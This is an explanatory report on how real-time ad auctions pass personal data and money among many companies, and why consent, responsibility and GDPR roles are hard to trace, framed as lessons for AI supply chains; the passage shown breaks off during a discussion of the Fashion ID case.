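# Accountability in Automated Systems Run by Many Companies: Lessons from Real-Time Ad Auctions for AI Supply Chains

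## How does a real-time ad auction work, and what is accountability?

Real-time bidding (RTB) is an automated auction in which many bidders compete for one advertising slot while a web page or app loads. Companies send one another data about the person loading the page so that each bidder can decide how much it would pay to reach that person. Each targeted advertisement exposes a person's information to thousands of advertisers and data brokers, according to Lena Cohen's *Online Behavioral Ads Fuel the Surveillance Industry* (2025), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

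Since the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018, authorities in Europe and the United States have tried to decide which of these companies must answer for what happens to the data. Companies now build many AI products in a similar way, from several firms' models, data and tools, and it is also unclear who must answer for the results.

Most auction traffic follows OpenRTB, a technical standard that sets the format of the messages. IAB Tech Lab's *OpenRTB API Specification Version 2.5* (2016) traces it to a pilot project that three buying-side and three selling-side companies began in November 2010. They first wanted a common way to exchange lists of blocked advertisers. The bidding protocol came a few months later, and in January 2012 the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), the industry's trade body, adopted it as a standard. OpenRTB's stated mission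 is to spur growth in these markets by giving buyers and sellers a common language, and its drafters said they did not want to regulate how each business operates. IAB Tech Lab, the IAB's technical arm, still revises the standard and in 2026 invited comments on new fields for live broadcasts, according to TV Technology's *IAB Tech Lab Announces New OpenRTB Attributes*.

### One page load

Suppose Ana opens an article about depression on the website of Harbour News, a regional newspaper. Ana and the companies in this example are invented, but the messages follow version 2.6 of the standard.

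Harbour News is the publisher, which owns the site where the ad will appear. Ana has already entered her privacy choices in a pop-up from a consent management platform (CMP), which stored them in a coded text called the TC String. The page contains an empty 300-by-250-pixel rectangle and a few lines of code. The code makes Ana's browser contact Slotline, a supply-side platform (SSP) that sells ad slots for Harbour News and other publishers. Slotline directs the browser to Midmarket, an ad exchange that runs the auction between sellers and bidders. In practice, one firm often acts as both SSP and exchange. They are separate here only to make the steps clear.

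Midmarket now writes a bid request, the message that describes the slot and the visitor. It sends copies to Larkbid, Oakbid and Pinebid, which are demand-side platforms (DSPs), companies that bid on behalf of advertisers. A real exchange may send many more copies.

For the DSPs to recognise Ana, Midmarket has to identify her by a number they already use. A company can read only the cookies it placed in the browser, so Midmarket knows Ana by one number and Larkbid knows her by another. The two companies matched their numbers on an earlier day, through a procedure that IAB Tech Lab calls cookie syncing. While Ana was reading another page, Midmarket made her browser load an invisible image from Larkbid. Larkbid read its own cookie and sent the browser back to Midmarket with Larkbid's number for Ana in the web address. Midmarket then stored the pair of numbers in a match table. Companies usually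 keep these entries for 14 to 60 days. An exchange needs a match with every DSP it works with, so IAB Tech Lab suggests syncing with about five partners at a time to limit the burden on the page.

Midmarket allows 120 milliseconds for bids to arrive, including the time messages spend crossing the internet. This figure appears in one of IAB Tech Lab's sample requests. An exchange can state a limit in each request, and that limit overrides any guidance it gave bidders beforehand.

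Within that time, Larkbid looks up its number for Ana and finds that she viewed walking boots last week in the online shop of Tarn Boots, a Larkbid client. Tarn wants to reach such people again, so Larkbid bids €4.20. Oakbid has bought data from a broker that lists Ana as a likely car buyer, and it bids €2.80 for a carmaker. Pinebid has no suitable campaign and declines. The industry quotes prices per thousand showings, so Larkbid is offering 0.42 cents to show Ana an advertisement once. If Midmarket runs a first-price auction, Larkbid pays its own bid. Under the "second price plus" rule, the default in the standard, it pays slightly more than Oakbid's 0.28 cents.

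Midmarket picks Larkbid and notifies it by calling a web address that Larkbid put in its bid. This call, the win notice, can include the final price. The code for the advertisement arrives either in the bid or in Larkbid's reply to the win notice, and the boots appear beside the article. Larkbid owes money only after the event Midmarket charges for, which may be the delivery of the advertisement or its appearance on the visible part of the screen. Midmarket then sends a separate billing notice.

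### What bidders receive, including the losers

A bid request groups its contents into objects, and the table sets out typical ones with the values they might hold for Ana.

| Part of the request | Typical fields | For Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Slot | Format, size, position, minimum price | Banner, 300 by 250 pixels |
| Page | Web address, topic, previous page, search terms that led there | The address of the article on depression |
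| Device | IP address, browser, model, operating system, language | Her laptop's IP address and browser version |
| Location | Coordinates, city, postcode | Her town |
| Person | The exchange's number, the bidder's number, keywords, categories from data providers | Her number in Larkbid's records; "auto intenders" |
| Legal signals | Whether the GDPR applies, the TC String | Yes; her recorded choices |
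| Auction terms | Deadline, pricing rule, companies in the chain of payment | 120 milliseconds; first price |

The protocol requires very little of this information. A request needs only a request number and one ad slot, and everything about the page, the device and the person is either optional or what the standard calls "recommended". IAB Tech Lab explains that this word describes what the market expects and is not advice to send the data. A request with only the required fields would not identify the website, and few buyers would want it, so the pressure to disclose comes more from the market than from the protocol. Individual exchanges also add their own requirements. Index Exchange, for example, requires the device object in its *List of supported OpenRTB bid request fields for sellers*.

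Companies also remove some personal data from the request. Version 2.6 marks the fields for gender and year of birth as obsolete, though the free-form categories can still hold either. The Media Grid's *Device Object*, another exchange's documentation, describes removing two strong identifiers, the IP address and the device's advertising identifier, when a person has opted out under the GDPR or its Californian counterpart. The rest of the message stays. Where cookies and device identifiers are missing, a publisher can supply a substitute. Google's *OpenRTB Integration* describes encrypted or hashed user numbers that publishers create and bidders can use for interest-based targeting.

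The winner gets the advertising slot, but all three DSPs received the data before Midmarket knew who would win. Pinebid did not bid, but it still has its copy of the message, with the article's address and whatever identified Ana. *Why am I really seeing that ad?* (2019), an explainer from the campaign group Privacy International, describes how companies link such a message to what they already know about the person or browser, such as browsing history and predictions of age or income. A DSP has to do this before it can decide on a price, so the linking happens whether or not the DSP wins.

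After the auction, a losing bidder can also get a loss notice with a code for the reason it lost. Verve, an exchange that supports these notices, lists in its *bid loss notification* the data a bidder can ask for, including the lowest price that would have won. Exchanges may withhold the winning price. The standard's messages cover requests, bids, and notices of winning, billing and losing. None of these messages retrieves the data that losing companies received with the requests or confirms that those companies deleted it.

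Each company has a commercial reason to take part. Harbour News supplies the page and its reader, and earns money from advertisers without having to negotiate with them. Slotline finds buyers for the slot, Midmarket provides the marketplace, and intermediaries like these commonly take a share of the price. Larkbid brings the advertisers' budgets and its own records about people, and charges for using both well. Tarn Boots pays for all of it in the hope of selling boots to someone who nearly bought a pair. The targeting can be very precise. Privacy International gives the example of an advertiser bidding to reach low-income women who have visited a brand's website and are now near one of its shops. One company may hold several of these roles, as Google does. The European Commission's competition decision *Google* (2025) concerns that company's conduct in the market.

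### Accountability as a relationship

Suppose that some months later a data broker lists Ana among people with depression. Somebody inferred this from the article's web address, and any company that received the bid request could have done so. Ana wants to hold somebody accountable, but whether she can depends largely on what "accountable" means.

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, thought the word "accountability" had come to mean almost nothing by the 2000s. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he compared the concept to a dustbin full of good intentions and proposed a narrow definition that an observer could check against facts. Under this definition, accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is the body the actor answers to. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and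 the actor may face consequences.

Bovens included the last element, the possibility of consequences, because without it an actor is merely volunteering information. This caused some debate, since one could argue that explaining oneself before a critical audience is enough. Consequences must be possible, but nobody has to impose them. He preferred the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries can obtain redress without the power to punish, and because a forum may reward good conduct. The forum also does not have to act itself. For example, an audit office can expose waste and leave it to parliament to apply pressure.

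Harbour News's privacy policy fails this test. It is an account of sorts, but it is addressed to nobody in particular, and a reader who finds it evasive has no one to question. Bovens makes the same point about transparency in general, which can give a forum useful information but cannot replace the forum. A contract between Midmarket and Larkbid might pass. If Midmarket can inspect what Larkbid does with bid requests, question it and stop dealing with it, then Larkbid is accountable to Midmarket. Larkbid is still not accountable to Ana, who is not a party to the contract and may have different complaints.

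Bovens wrote his definition with the institutions of the European Union in mind, but it allows the actor to be an organisation, and later writers have applied it to software. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) read it as leaving four questions to settle in each case: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. All four are open to dispute in the ad auction.

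Accountability in this sense differs from blame. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology and one of Cooper's co-authors, adopted the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account, in which people deserve blame for a harm if they caused it through a faulty action. Cooper and colleagues point out that people who deserve blame should nearly always have to answer for what they did, but people who have to answer do not always deserve blame. A company may have to answer because of its position, its resources or its ability to explain what happened. Harbour News could owe Ana an explanation even if it chose its partners with care. A broker who secretly inferred her condition is to blame even if no regulator ever hears of it, though in that case the broker is accountable to nobody.

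Liability is a legal duty to bear a cost, typically to compensate someone for harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that writers often confuse it with responsibility as a whole. A company can meet a liability without explaining anything. Larkbid could pay Ana a settlement, admit nothing and carry on as before, and she would still not know who classified her. In Bovens's scheme, compensation is one of the consequences an actor may face after it has given an explanation and been judged.

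### The problem of many hands

Even with a willing forum, Ana has to say who the actor is. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues that individuals can still be held responsible under two conditions. The person's act or omission must be a cause of the outcome, and the person must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Thompson then spends much of the argument rejecting bad excuses, several of which resemble those made about the auction.

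Thompson, borrowing from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, adjusts the test for causes to deal with the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". An act counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome, had no other sufficient act been present. Larkbid, Oakbid and Pinebid all had the same data, so whichever of them passed Ana's reading habits to the broker could truthfully say that another might have done so anyway. If that excused one company, it would excuse all of them, and nobody would be responsible even though one of them passed on the data.

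Ignorance is an excuse only if it was neither negligent nor deliberate. It does not excuse an executive who failed to foresee a particular lapse if mistakes of that kind were probable and the executive should have known it. By this standard, Midmarket has a weak excuse if it did not know what Pinebid would do with a bid request but knew that recipients often have reasons to keep them. People who say "I had no choice" usually mean that their choices were unattractive. Harbour News may have found no buyer who would pay well for a slot without data about the reader, but it still decided to sell the slot with that data. How much that decision should count against it depends on which alternatives it really had.

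Thompson also recommends describing the outcome precisely. Perhaps nobody caused "the loss of Ana's privacy", but one identifiable company sent the address of a health article to a DSP, and another identifiable company attached it to a profile. This advice is useful because data protection law also breaks events into separate acts.

Thompson concedes that even after an inquiry has found every individual fault, those faults together may not account for all the harm. Thompson proposes making named people responsible for the organisation's design, with a duty to watch for structural defects and correct them or recommend corrections. These overseers have to be independent of the organisation and also know it well, but knowing it well tends to undermine their independence.

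When all the hands belong to one organisation, a forum can avoid sorting out each person's part. Bovens describes two ways to do this: a court can hold the whole agency to account as a single legal person, or parliament can call the minister and leave the minister to deal with the subordinates. Neither works for the auction, because the hands in Ana's case belong to separate companies, with no minister above them and no legal person that includes them all. A regulator can treat Midmarket as one actor and so avoid asking which engineer did what, but this makes it no easier to divide responsibility between Midmarket and Larkbid.

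Nissenbaum warned in 1996 of four barriers to accountability in societies that rely on computers, which Cooper and colleagues restate. They are the problem of many hands, the habit of treating "bugs" as unavoidable, the habit of blaming the computer as if it were a moral agent, and the software industry's practice of owning its products while refusing liability for them. Nissenbaum feared situations in which nobody takes responsibility, sometimes out of real confusion and sometimes deliberately. The OpenRTB specification illustrates the last barrier. IAB Tech Lab offers it "as is", without warranty, and declares its users solely responsible for complying with the law, including the GDPR.

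### Three roles under the GDPR

The GDPR addresses the problem of many hands by assigning duties to roles. It covers personal data, which is any information about an identified or identifiable person. Article 4 mentions online identifiers, so Ana's number in a match table can qualify even without her name. The article also defines two of these roles. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on a controller's behalf.

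Under Article 26, parties that make those decisions together are joint controllers. They must agree openly on who performs which duty, such as informing people and replying to their requests, and make the essence of that arrangement available. Ana may exercise her rights against each of them, whatever they agree. Under Article 28, a processor needs a contract, may act only on the controller's documented instructions, and may not bring in another processor without the controller's authorisation. If it starts to decide purposes and means for itself, it counts as a controller for that use, even if the contract calls it a processor.

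The Regulation has its own accountability principle. Under Article 5(1), companies must, among other things, use data lawfully and transparently, for specified purposes, and use no more than they need. Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for following these rules and for being able to demonstrate that it does. A controller that complied but kept no evidence would struggle to meet the second requirement. In Bovens's terms, the controller is the actor, and Article 5(2) obliges it to explain its conduct. The forum is mainly the national data protection authority, which can demand information, reach a decision and impose a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The principle applies only to controllers. Processors have narrower duties, so a company can benefit from presenting itself as a processor.

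A company can hold different roles for different processing operations, such as collecting, sending or storing data. The roles below are provisional because regulators and courts have argued over several of them.

| Company | What it decides | Provisional role |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour News (publisher) | To place the advertising code on its page and sell the slot with data | Controller for collecting the data and passing it on |
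| The CMP | Little, if it only shows the pop-up and records the answer | Processor for Harbour News |
| Slotline (SSP) | How to collect and package the data for sale | Joint controller with Harbour News, or its processor if it truly follows instructions |
| Midmarket (exchange) | Which DSPs receive the request; how to use its match table | Controller for sending the requests |
| Larkbid, Oakbid, Pinebid (DSPs) | How to match, profile and store | Controllers for their own records |
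| Tarn Boots (advertiser) | Whom to reach, and for what purpose | Controller for its customer data, perhaps jointly with Larkbid for the campaign |

Whether Larkbid counts as Tarn's processor depends on what it does with the data. If it only compared bid requests with a list of shoppers that Tarn supplied, then discarded the requests, it could fairly claim to be Tarn's processor. Once it uses what it learns about Ana to improve bids for other clients, it is pursuing a purpose of its own. Both uses can happen on the same server within the same 120 milliseconds, so a contract that labels Larkbid a processor throughout would accurately describe only the first.

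Even though Pinebid bought nothing, it is a controller if it keeps the request to enrich its profiles, and it then bears the full burden of proof under Article 5(2). Ana could demand a copy of the data it holds about her, but she would first have to find out that Pinebid exists.

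## Why could participants not trace what happened to data and money?

Ana would struggle to find Pinebid, and Harbour News, whose page started the auction, may never have heard of it. Tarn Boots paid for the advertisement but may not know how much of its money reached Harbour News. Data and money were hard to trace for four main reasons: exchanges copied data to many recipients at once, intermediaries resold slots to one another, companies kept records in incompatible formats, and contracts restricted access to logs, the detailed records of each impression (one showing of an advertisement). A company with several roles, such as Google, could trace more, but most participants could see little beyond the companies they traded with directly. Researchers who study AI supply chains call this limit an accountability horizon.

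### Data copied to many recipients

Midmarket can record every DSP to which it sent Ana's bid request, but it cannot see what they do with it. Pinebid could delete its copy, add it to a profile or sell it to a broker, and Midmarket's records would look the same. Harbour News knows even less, because it deals with Slotline and may not know which DSPs Midmarket supplies. Midmarket can forbid resale of the data by contract, but it then needs a way to discover a breach. In a report quoted in MediaPost's *Privacy Watchdog Issues New Warnings About Real-Time Bidding*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights group, similarly complained that once the data is broadcast, there is no technical way to stop recipients from passing it on.

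In 2022 the ICCL estimated that these broadcasts happen an average of 376 times a day for each internet user in Europe, 462 in the United Kingdom and 747 in the United States, as reported in Silicon UK's *UK Web Users’ Data ‘Shared 987 Times Per Day’*. It put the totals at 197 billion broadcasts a day in Europe and 294 billion in the United States. The ICCL used 30 days of data from a Google feed available to the industry but not to the public. It combined the data with population statistics, according to HotHardware's *Disturbing Privacy Report Finds Your Data Is Sold Up To One Thousand*.

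The ICCL considers these figures low, partly because they leave out Meta and Amazon. They are also rough. Dividing the American total by the American average gives about 394 million people, more than the country's population, so the two were presumably calculated on different bases. Outsiders cannot check the feed, and the ICCL was in a legal dispute with the ad industry when it published. The figures also count broadcasts rather than recipients. Google allowed 4,698 companies to receive data about people in the United States, but this does not mean that all of them received every request, so multiplying broadcasts by companies would overstate the exposure.

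Google replied that it does not share personally identifiable information and that publishers must prove they have consent before showing personalised ads. However, data can be personal under the GDPR without including a name, and a consent signal can be false.

### Resale and the lists of authorised sellers

An exchange sometimes buys from a reseller instead of the company that works for the publisher. Suppose Slotline offers Ana's slot to Crosslot, a reseller, which offers it to Midmarket. Harbour News can see what Slotline pays it, and Larkbid can see what it pays Midmarket, but neither can see what Crosslot keeps. *A Network Routing Approach to Supply Path Optimization in Programmatic Advertising* (Bădică and Bădică, 2026) points out that intermediaries usually charge a percentage and rarely disclose it in the bid request. These percentages compound, so if three companies in a chain each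 keep 10 percent of what they receive, the last one passes on about 73 of every 100 units.

Buyers encounter more resale with some SSPs than with others. The Association of National Advertisers (ANA), an American trade body, compared several SSPs in its *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023). The most direct SSP had direct access to the site for 97 percent of what it sold, while the least direct had such access for only 13 percent and resold the rest.

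Long chains also made fraud easier. A low-quality site could claim to be a respected newspaper, and a buyer several steps away had no reliable way to check. The IAB responded with three standards:

- **ads.txt**, introduced in 2017, is a file that a publisher posts on its own site. It lists the companies that may sell the publisher's slots, the account for each, and whether the company is a direct seller or a reseller.
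- **sellers.json** is a file that an SSP or exchange posts. It lists the accounts that the company may pay and classes their owners as publishers, intermediaries or both.
- **The supply chain object** is part of the bid request. Each company that handles the sale adds its own domain and the account of the seller it will pay. A flag declares whether the chain reaches back to the site's owner, as PPC Land's *supplychain object* explains.

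Larkbid can use these to check the sale backwards. Midmarket's sellers.json should show that the account it will pay belongs to Crosslot. Crosslot's file should point to Slotline, and Slotline's to Harbour News. Harbour News's ads.txt file should list Slotline as a direct seller and Crosslot and Midmarket as resellers. If everything agrees, Larkbid knows that the publisher has authorised these companies and that the accounts exist, but it still cannot be certain where the advertisement will appear.

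Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq (2022), in *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation*, show how a site can pass these checks and still mislead the buyer. In their example, a sports news site lets an unrelated, low-quality site use its exchange account in return for a share of the revenue. The low-quality site lists the account in its ads.txt, and the exchange's sellers.json confirms that the account exists, so the basic checks succeed. The industry calls this sharing between unrelated sites "dark pooling". A buyer could reject every request in which the site and the account holder differ, but this would also block sister sites that share an account for convenience.

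Vekaria and colleagues also compared the files of 251 misinformation sites and 251 ordinary sites of similar popularity, using data from February 2022. The files of 83 percent of the misinformation sites and 65 percent of the ordinary ones listed account numbers that did not exist in the exchange's file. Some of these may have been old entries that nobody had removed, but a buyer cannot tell an old entry from a false one. The researchers also examined live traffic and confirmed that misinformation sites were using 297 shared accounts across 38 exchanges. Two years later, *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024) still described low adoption and a lack of enforcement.

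Even accurate files would not lead Ana to Pinebid. Google's *Bid transparency with the SupplyChain Object* says the supply chain object lists companies in the direct flow of payment. According to Kevel's *SupplyChain (schain) object*, version 1.0 has no entries for companies outside that flow, although its drafters expected a later version to add them. Pinebid paid nothing for the slot, and a broker that later bought Pinebid's data would have no part in the sale either, so neither would be listed.

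The demand chain object, a counterpart for buyers, has the same limitation. Publishers could see which system was bidding but not who was behind the bid, according to PPC Land's *demandchain object*, and the object addresses that gap. But it too traces payment, and under current versions of OpenRTB a DSP attaches it to a bid. Pinebid made no bid, so it had nothing to attach the object to. Money is easier to follow than data because the payer and the recipient each record a payment, and both have a reason to check the amount. When Pinebid copies Ana's data into a profile, no other company needs to record it.

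### Records in incompatible formats

Two companies may both have a record of the same advertisement, but someone has to establish that the records describe the same event. ISBA, which represents British advertisers, commissioned the accounting firm PwC to try this on a large scale. The resulting *Programmatic Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2020) covered 15 advertisers, 12 publishers, five DSPs, six SSPs and about £100 million of British ad spending.

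PwC collected data from 1 January to 20 March 2020 and found 267 million impressions that these advertisers had bought from these publishers. It could match only 31 million of them, or 12 percent, from end to end. Companies recorded dates and money in different formats. A date might appear as 11.01.20, which could mean January or November, or as a count of milliseconds. Amounts were in pounds or dollars, with anywhere from two to nineteen decimal places. Some companies kept a record of every impression, while others kept only totals, from which individual impressions can't be recovered. DSPs also recorded details that the selling side did not. A DSP could see its winning bid and an SSP could see its revenue, but often neither could match its entries to the other's.

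The participants were among the best-known advertisers and publishers, and PwC expected the rest of the market to be no better. Only 19 percent of the advertisers' impressions appeared on the participating publishers' sites. On these figures, PwC traced about 2 percent of all the impressions the advertisers bought.

### Where 100 units of spending went

For the impressions it could match, PwC calculated how the advertiser's money was divided on average.

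| Recipient or category | Units taken | Units left |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | 7 | 93 |
| DSP | 8 | 85 |
| Other buying-side technology, such as ad serving, verification and data | 10 | 75 |
| Unexplained | 15 | 60 |
| SSP | 8 | 52 |
| Other selling-side technology | 1 | 51 |
| Publisher | 51 | 0 |

If Tarn Boots had spent these 100 units with full access to its suppliers' records, it could have seen 25 go to its agency, its DSP and other buying-side companies, and the remaining 75 go towards the ad slot. The SSP's records would have shown only 60 arriving. After selling-side fees, Harbour News would have received 51. Nobody could account for the 15 units missing between the 75 sent and the 60 that arrived, which made up almost a third of the 49 units that did not reach the publisher.

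ISBA listed several possible causes of the unexplained share, including fees that did not appear in the data, resale between technology companies, currency conversion, and price adjustments after the auction. The gap is therefore not proof of theft. PwC also estimated some figures where data were missing. The unexplained share is an average, and it ranged from 0 to 86 percent across supply chains. These figures cover only the 12 percent of impressions that PwC could match, and the money behind the other 88 percent may have been divided differently.

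### Contracts that restrict access to logs

PwC also struggled to obtain the data, whatever its format. Advertisers and publishers were keen to share their own figures, but intermediaries held much of what PwC needed. Up to four parties had to approve access to a single dataset covering one part of one supply chain, and some intermediaries were unsure what permission they needed. The access and formatting problems together delayed the study by nine months.

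ANA had similar trouble in the United States. Sixty-seven of its members wanted to take part in its study, but legal and other obstacles kept 46 of them from obtaining logs from their suppliers. The project asked 19 suppliers for logs, and 12 provided them. The Trade Desk and Amazon, two leading DSPs, did not participate.

Kroll, an investigations firm, conducted 35 interviews for ANA, mainly with intermediaries. Its sources described contracts as "generally only one level deep". In a simple case, the advertiser has a contract with its agency, the agency with a DSP, the DSP with an SSP, and the SSP with the publisher. Tarn Boots could read its agreement with the agency, but it would probably have no right to see the terms between its DSP and Midmarket. Agencies also tend to negotiate one contract for all their clients. This can secure better prices, but the terms may not suit any particular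 client.

Several of Kroll's interviewees thought that buyers had all the transparency they needed, because logs showed the path of each impression from advertiser to publisher. This view has some support, since Kroll found that many buyers did not know what log files were, how to get them or what to do with them. Some advertisers had chosen not to manage their own buying because they did not want the liability that came with knowing more. Thompson would not accept this ignorance as an excuse, because it is deliberate. ISBA found that publishers, for their part, rarely used their right to audit their SSPs.

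### What later studies could trace

ISBA and PwC repeated their study in 2023, and the unexplained share of spending fell from 15 percent to 3 percent. Mi3, an Australian trade publication, reported that more standardised data, better access to logs and clearer contracts had improved the matching. It also reported critics' objection that companies still could not match 96 percent of impressions from end to end. The remaining 4 percent may not be a decline from the 12 percent matched in 2020, because the earlier figure counted only impressions on the participating publishers' sites. If the critics counted every impression the advertisers bought, the equivalent figure for 2020 is about 2 percent, and matching had improved.

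ANA's study covered $123 million of spending and 35.5 billion impressions between September 2022 and January 2023. It reported that the unexplained share had fallen to zero and concluded that the gap had been due to missing data, not missing money, which is a stronger conclusion than the evidence allows. The project split its 21 advertisers between two technology platforms, which matched DSP and SSP records in different ways. The data from one platform showed no gap, but the data from the other showed a gap of 17 percent. ANA disclosed this in a footnote and used only the first platform's data to calculate how much went on fees. Fees on the two platforms were within one or two percentage points of each other, which supports the fee figures.

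The result of zero shows that companies can account for the money when suppliers provide detailed logs and somebody matches them impression by impression, but it cannot tell us what happened where suppliers withheld their logs. None of these studies tried to find out what losing bidders did with the data they received.

By 2024 most suppliers offered access to logs, though some limits remained, according to HispanicAd's *2024 Programmatic Benchmark Study*. In August, ANA (2026) reported a different measure, the share of spending that went to impressions meeting its quality standard. That share was 45.1 percent in the second quarter, up from 43.3 percent in the first. The comparable figure in its 2023 study was 36 percent. To qualify, an advertisement must be measurable, viewable and free of fraud, and must not appear on a site built mainly to carry advertising. In the first quarter, ANA put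 the share at 54.0 percent for stronger advertisers and 32.1 percent for weaker ones. Spending that falls short of the standard is not necessarily untraceable. It can include ordinary fees, as well as advertisements that ANA could trace to a particular page but that no one had a chance to see.

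## Can a website or ad company prove that a person consented?

Only one company records a click on "accept", unlike a payment, which both parties record. When Ana makes her choices on Harbour News, the CMP that showed her the pop-up records them. The bidders, Larkbid, Oakbid and Pinebid, don't see her choose. They receive a copy of the CMP's record, and their right to use her data may depend on it.

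EU law can require consent at two points. The ePrivacy Directive, an older law on electronic communications, requires it, with some exceptions, before a company stores a cookie on Ana's laptop or reads one already there. The GDPR then requires a legal basis for whatever the company does with the data, and for targeted advertising that basis is usually consent. Consent must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, so a pre-ticked box does not count. Under Article 7(1), the controller must be able to demonstrate that the person consented. If a regulator asks Larkbid why it profiled Ana, Larkbid has to produce evidence of her consent, even though it has only shown her advertisements and did not ask for that consent itself.

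### From a click to a TC String

IAB Europe, the trade body that runs the TCF, keeps a numbered register of the ad companies that take part, which it calls vendors. The register had 790 entries in February 2022, according to *Impossible Asks* (Veale, Nouwens and Teixeira Santos, 2022). Vendors pay an annual fee and accept IAB Europe's rules.

Suppose Ana clicks "accept all". The CMP writes a row of ones and zeros, with one bit for each purpose, such as building an advertising profile, and one for each vendor. The row also includes the date, the CMP's ID number and the version of the register it used. The CMP encodes the row as the TC String and stores it in Ana's browser.

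Slotline's code on the page gets the string from the CMP through a standard function. Slotline passes it to Midmarket, which copies it into every bid request. Larkbid decodes the string and checks two bits, one for profiling and one for its own number. If both are 1, Larkbid proceeds as though Ana had agreed. If either is 0, Larkbid is not allowed to rely on her consent for that purpose, but it already has the rest of the bid request and could ignore the zero.

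The string contains no picture of the pop-up and no log of what Ana did. If a fault made the CMP write the 1s while the pop-up was still loading, Larkbid would receive the same string as if she had read every line and agreed. A dishonest company that handles the string could also change a 0 to a 1. IAB Europe's rules forbade this, but the Belgian regulator found in 2022 that IAB Europe had taken no measures to detect such changes. Veale and colleagues warn that a false string spreads quickly, because every company that receives it may act on it and pass it on.

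In 2025 IAB Europe changed the format to remove an ambiguity. Some vendors rely on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that needs no consent but generally lets people object. A 0 in such a vendor's position could mean either that Ana had objected or that the pop-up had never listed the vendor. The difference mattered because the TCF also has "special purposes", to which users cannot object within the framework. A vendor could pursue these only if the pop-up had listed it, and the vendor could not always tell whether that had happened.

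Version 2.3 therefore requires the string to include a disclosed-vendors segment, with a 1 for each vendor that the pop-up listed and a 0 for each that it did not. IAB Europe's *All You Need to Know About the Transition to TCF v2.3* (2025) states that a string created from 1 March 2026 without the segment is invalid, while older strings stay valid until users renew or change their choices. Google's *Troubleshooting IAB EU TCF v2.3 implementation* states that if the segment is missing or leaves Google out, an error occurs and Google cannot act on the request.

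The change gives vendors a clearer message from the CMP, but the CMP is still their only source of evidence about what the user was shown. A 1 in the new segment means that the CMP reports having listed Larkbid, but Ana may not have seen the name, which might have been one of several hundred behind a link.

### How often the record was wrong

Researchers can test a CMP's record by visiting a site, making a choice and reading the resulting string. For *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, Matte, Bielova and Santos (2020) crawled 28,257 European websites and found TCF pop-ups on 1,426 of them. On 141 of these, about 10 percent, the string recorded consent before the visitor had chosen anything. They tested 560 sites more closely and found at least one suspected violation on 54 percent. The most common was pre-selected options, found on 236 sites. On 27 sites, about 5 percent of those tested,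 the string recorded consent after the visitor had expressly refused.

At a rate of 5 percent, a DSP that receives requests from 1,000 such sites would hold false consents from about 50 of them, and it could not tell those consent strings from the others. The study is old, and IAB Europe has since replaced the version of the framework it examined.

*Measuring Compliance of Consent Revocation on the Web* (2024) examined what happens when people withdraw consent. Of 281 sites using the TCF, 22 (about 8 percent) still stored a positive consent after the visitor had withdrawn it. On 101 sites, companies that had been told of the original consent were not told of the withdrawal. The second problem is more common and harder to detect from the consent string, because the CMP can record the withdrawal correctly while vendors still have their old copies.

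Recent American work covers a different legal system. In California a company may sell or share personal data until the person opts out, so the equivalent strings record refusals. *One String to Rule Them All* (Aziz and Wilson, 2026) reviews several earlier tests of whether those strings were right. Some used Global Privacy Control, a browser setting that automatically sends an opt-out to every site. About half of publishers failed to record that signal in the older American string, and one study found that only 15 percent recorded it correctly in the newer one. In the test closest to Ana's situation, researchers clicked through the pop-up by hand, and 17 percent of publishers failed to record the opt-out.

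Aziz and Wilson then checked whether the strings reached the companies that were supposed to read them. Between August and November 2025 they crawled 7,896 popular websites from Californian addresses, first without opting out and then opting out by several methods. In one crawl they inserted correct opt-out strings into the pages so that CMP errors could not affect the result. Across the dataset, 82.7 percent of the advertising companies never received a string, and opting out by any method only slightly reduced the loading of advertising material, including tracking pixels.

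These figures cover only traffic that passed through the browser, so they may miss strings that companies received from another company's server. Loading an ad for a Californian who has opted out is also not a breach in itself. However, an earlier experiment that Aziz and Wilson cite found that advertisers' bids for people who had opted out were, in most cases, statistically indistinguishable from their bids for people who had not. If bidders were acting on the opt-outs, they would probably bid less for people they could no longer profile.

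### What a site answers for when it embeds another company's code

Harbour News chose the CMP and placed Slotline's code on its page, so Ana might reasonably hold the newspaper responsible for everything that followed. In two cases about Facebook, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered how far such responsibility extends.

Wirtschaftsakademie, a German education company, ran a fan page on Facebook. In 2011 a regional data protection authority ordered it to deactivate the page because neither it nor Facebook had told visitors that Facebook was collecting their data with cookies. Wirtschaftsakademie replied that the authority should have pursued Facebook, since Facebook collected the data. Wirtschaftsakademie received only anonymous statistics, on terms it could not negotiate. The CJEU held both companies responsible, according to its press release *The administrator of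 a fan page on Facebook is jointly responsible* (2018). The Court reasoned that Wirtschaftsakademie had helped decide why and how Facebook processed visitors' data by choosing what kind of audience it wanted statistics about, and that using another company's platform did not exempt it from data protection law.

That judgment meant that any site using outside code might be responsible for whatever the code's supplier did with the data. The CJEU limited that responsibility in *Fashion ID* (2019). Fashion ID, an online clothes shop, had put Facebook's "Like" button on its pages. The button made each visitor's browser send data to Facebook, whether or not the visitor clicked it or had a Facebook account. A consumer association sued the shop for sending the data without consent.

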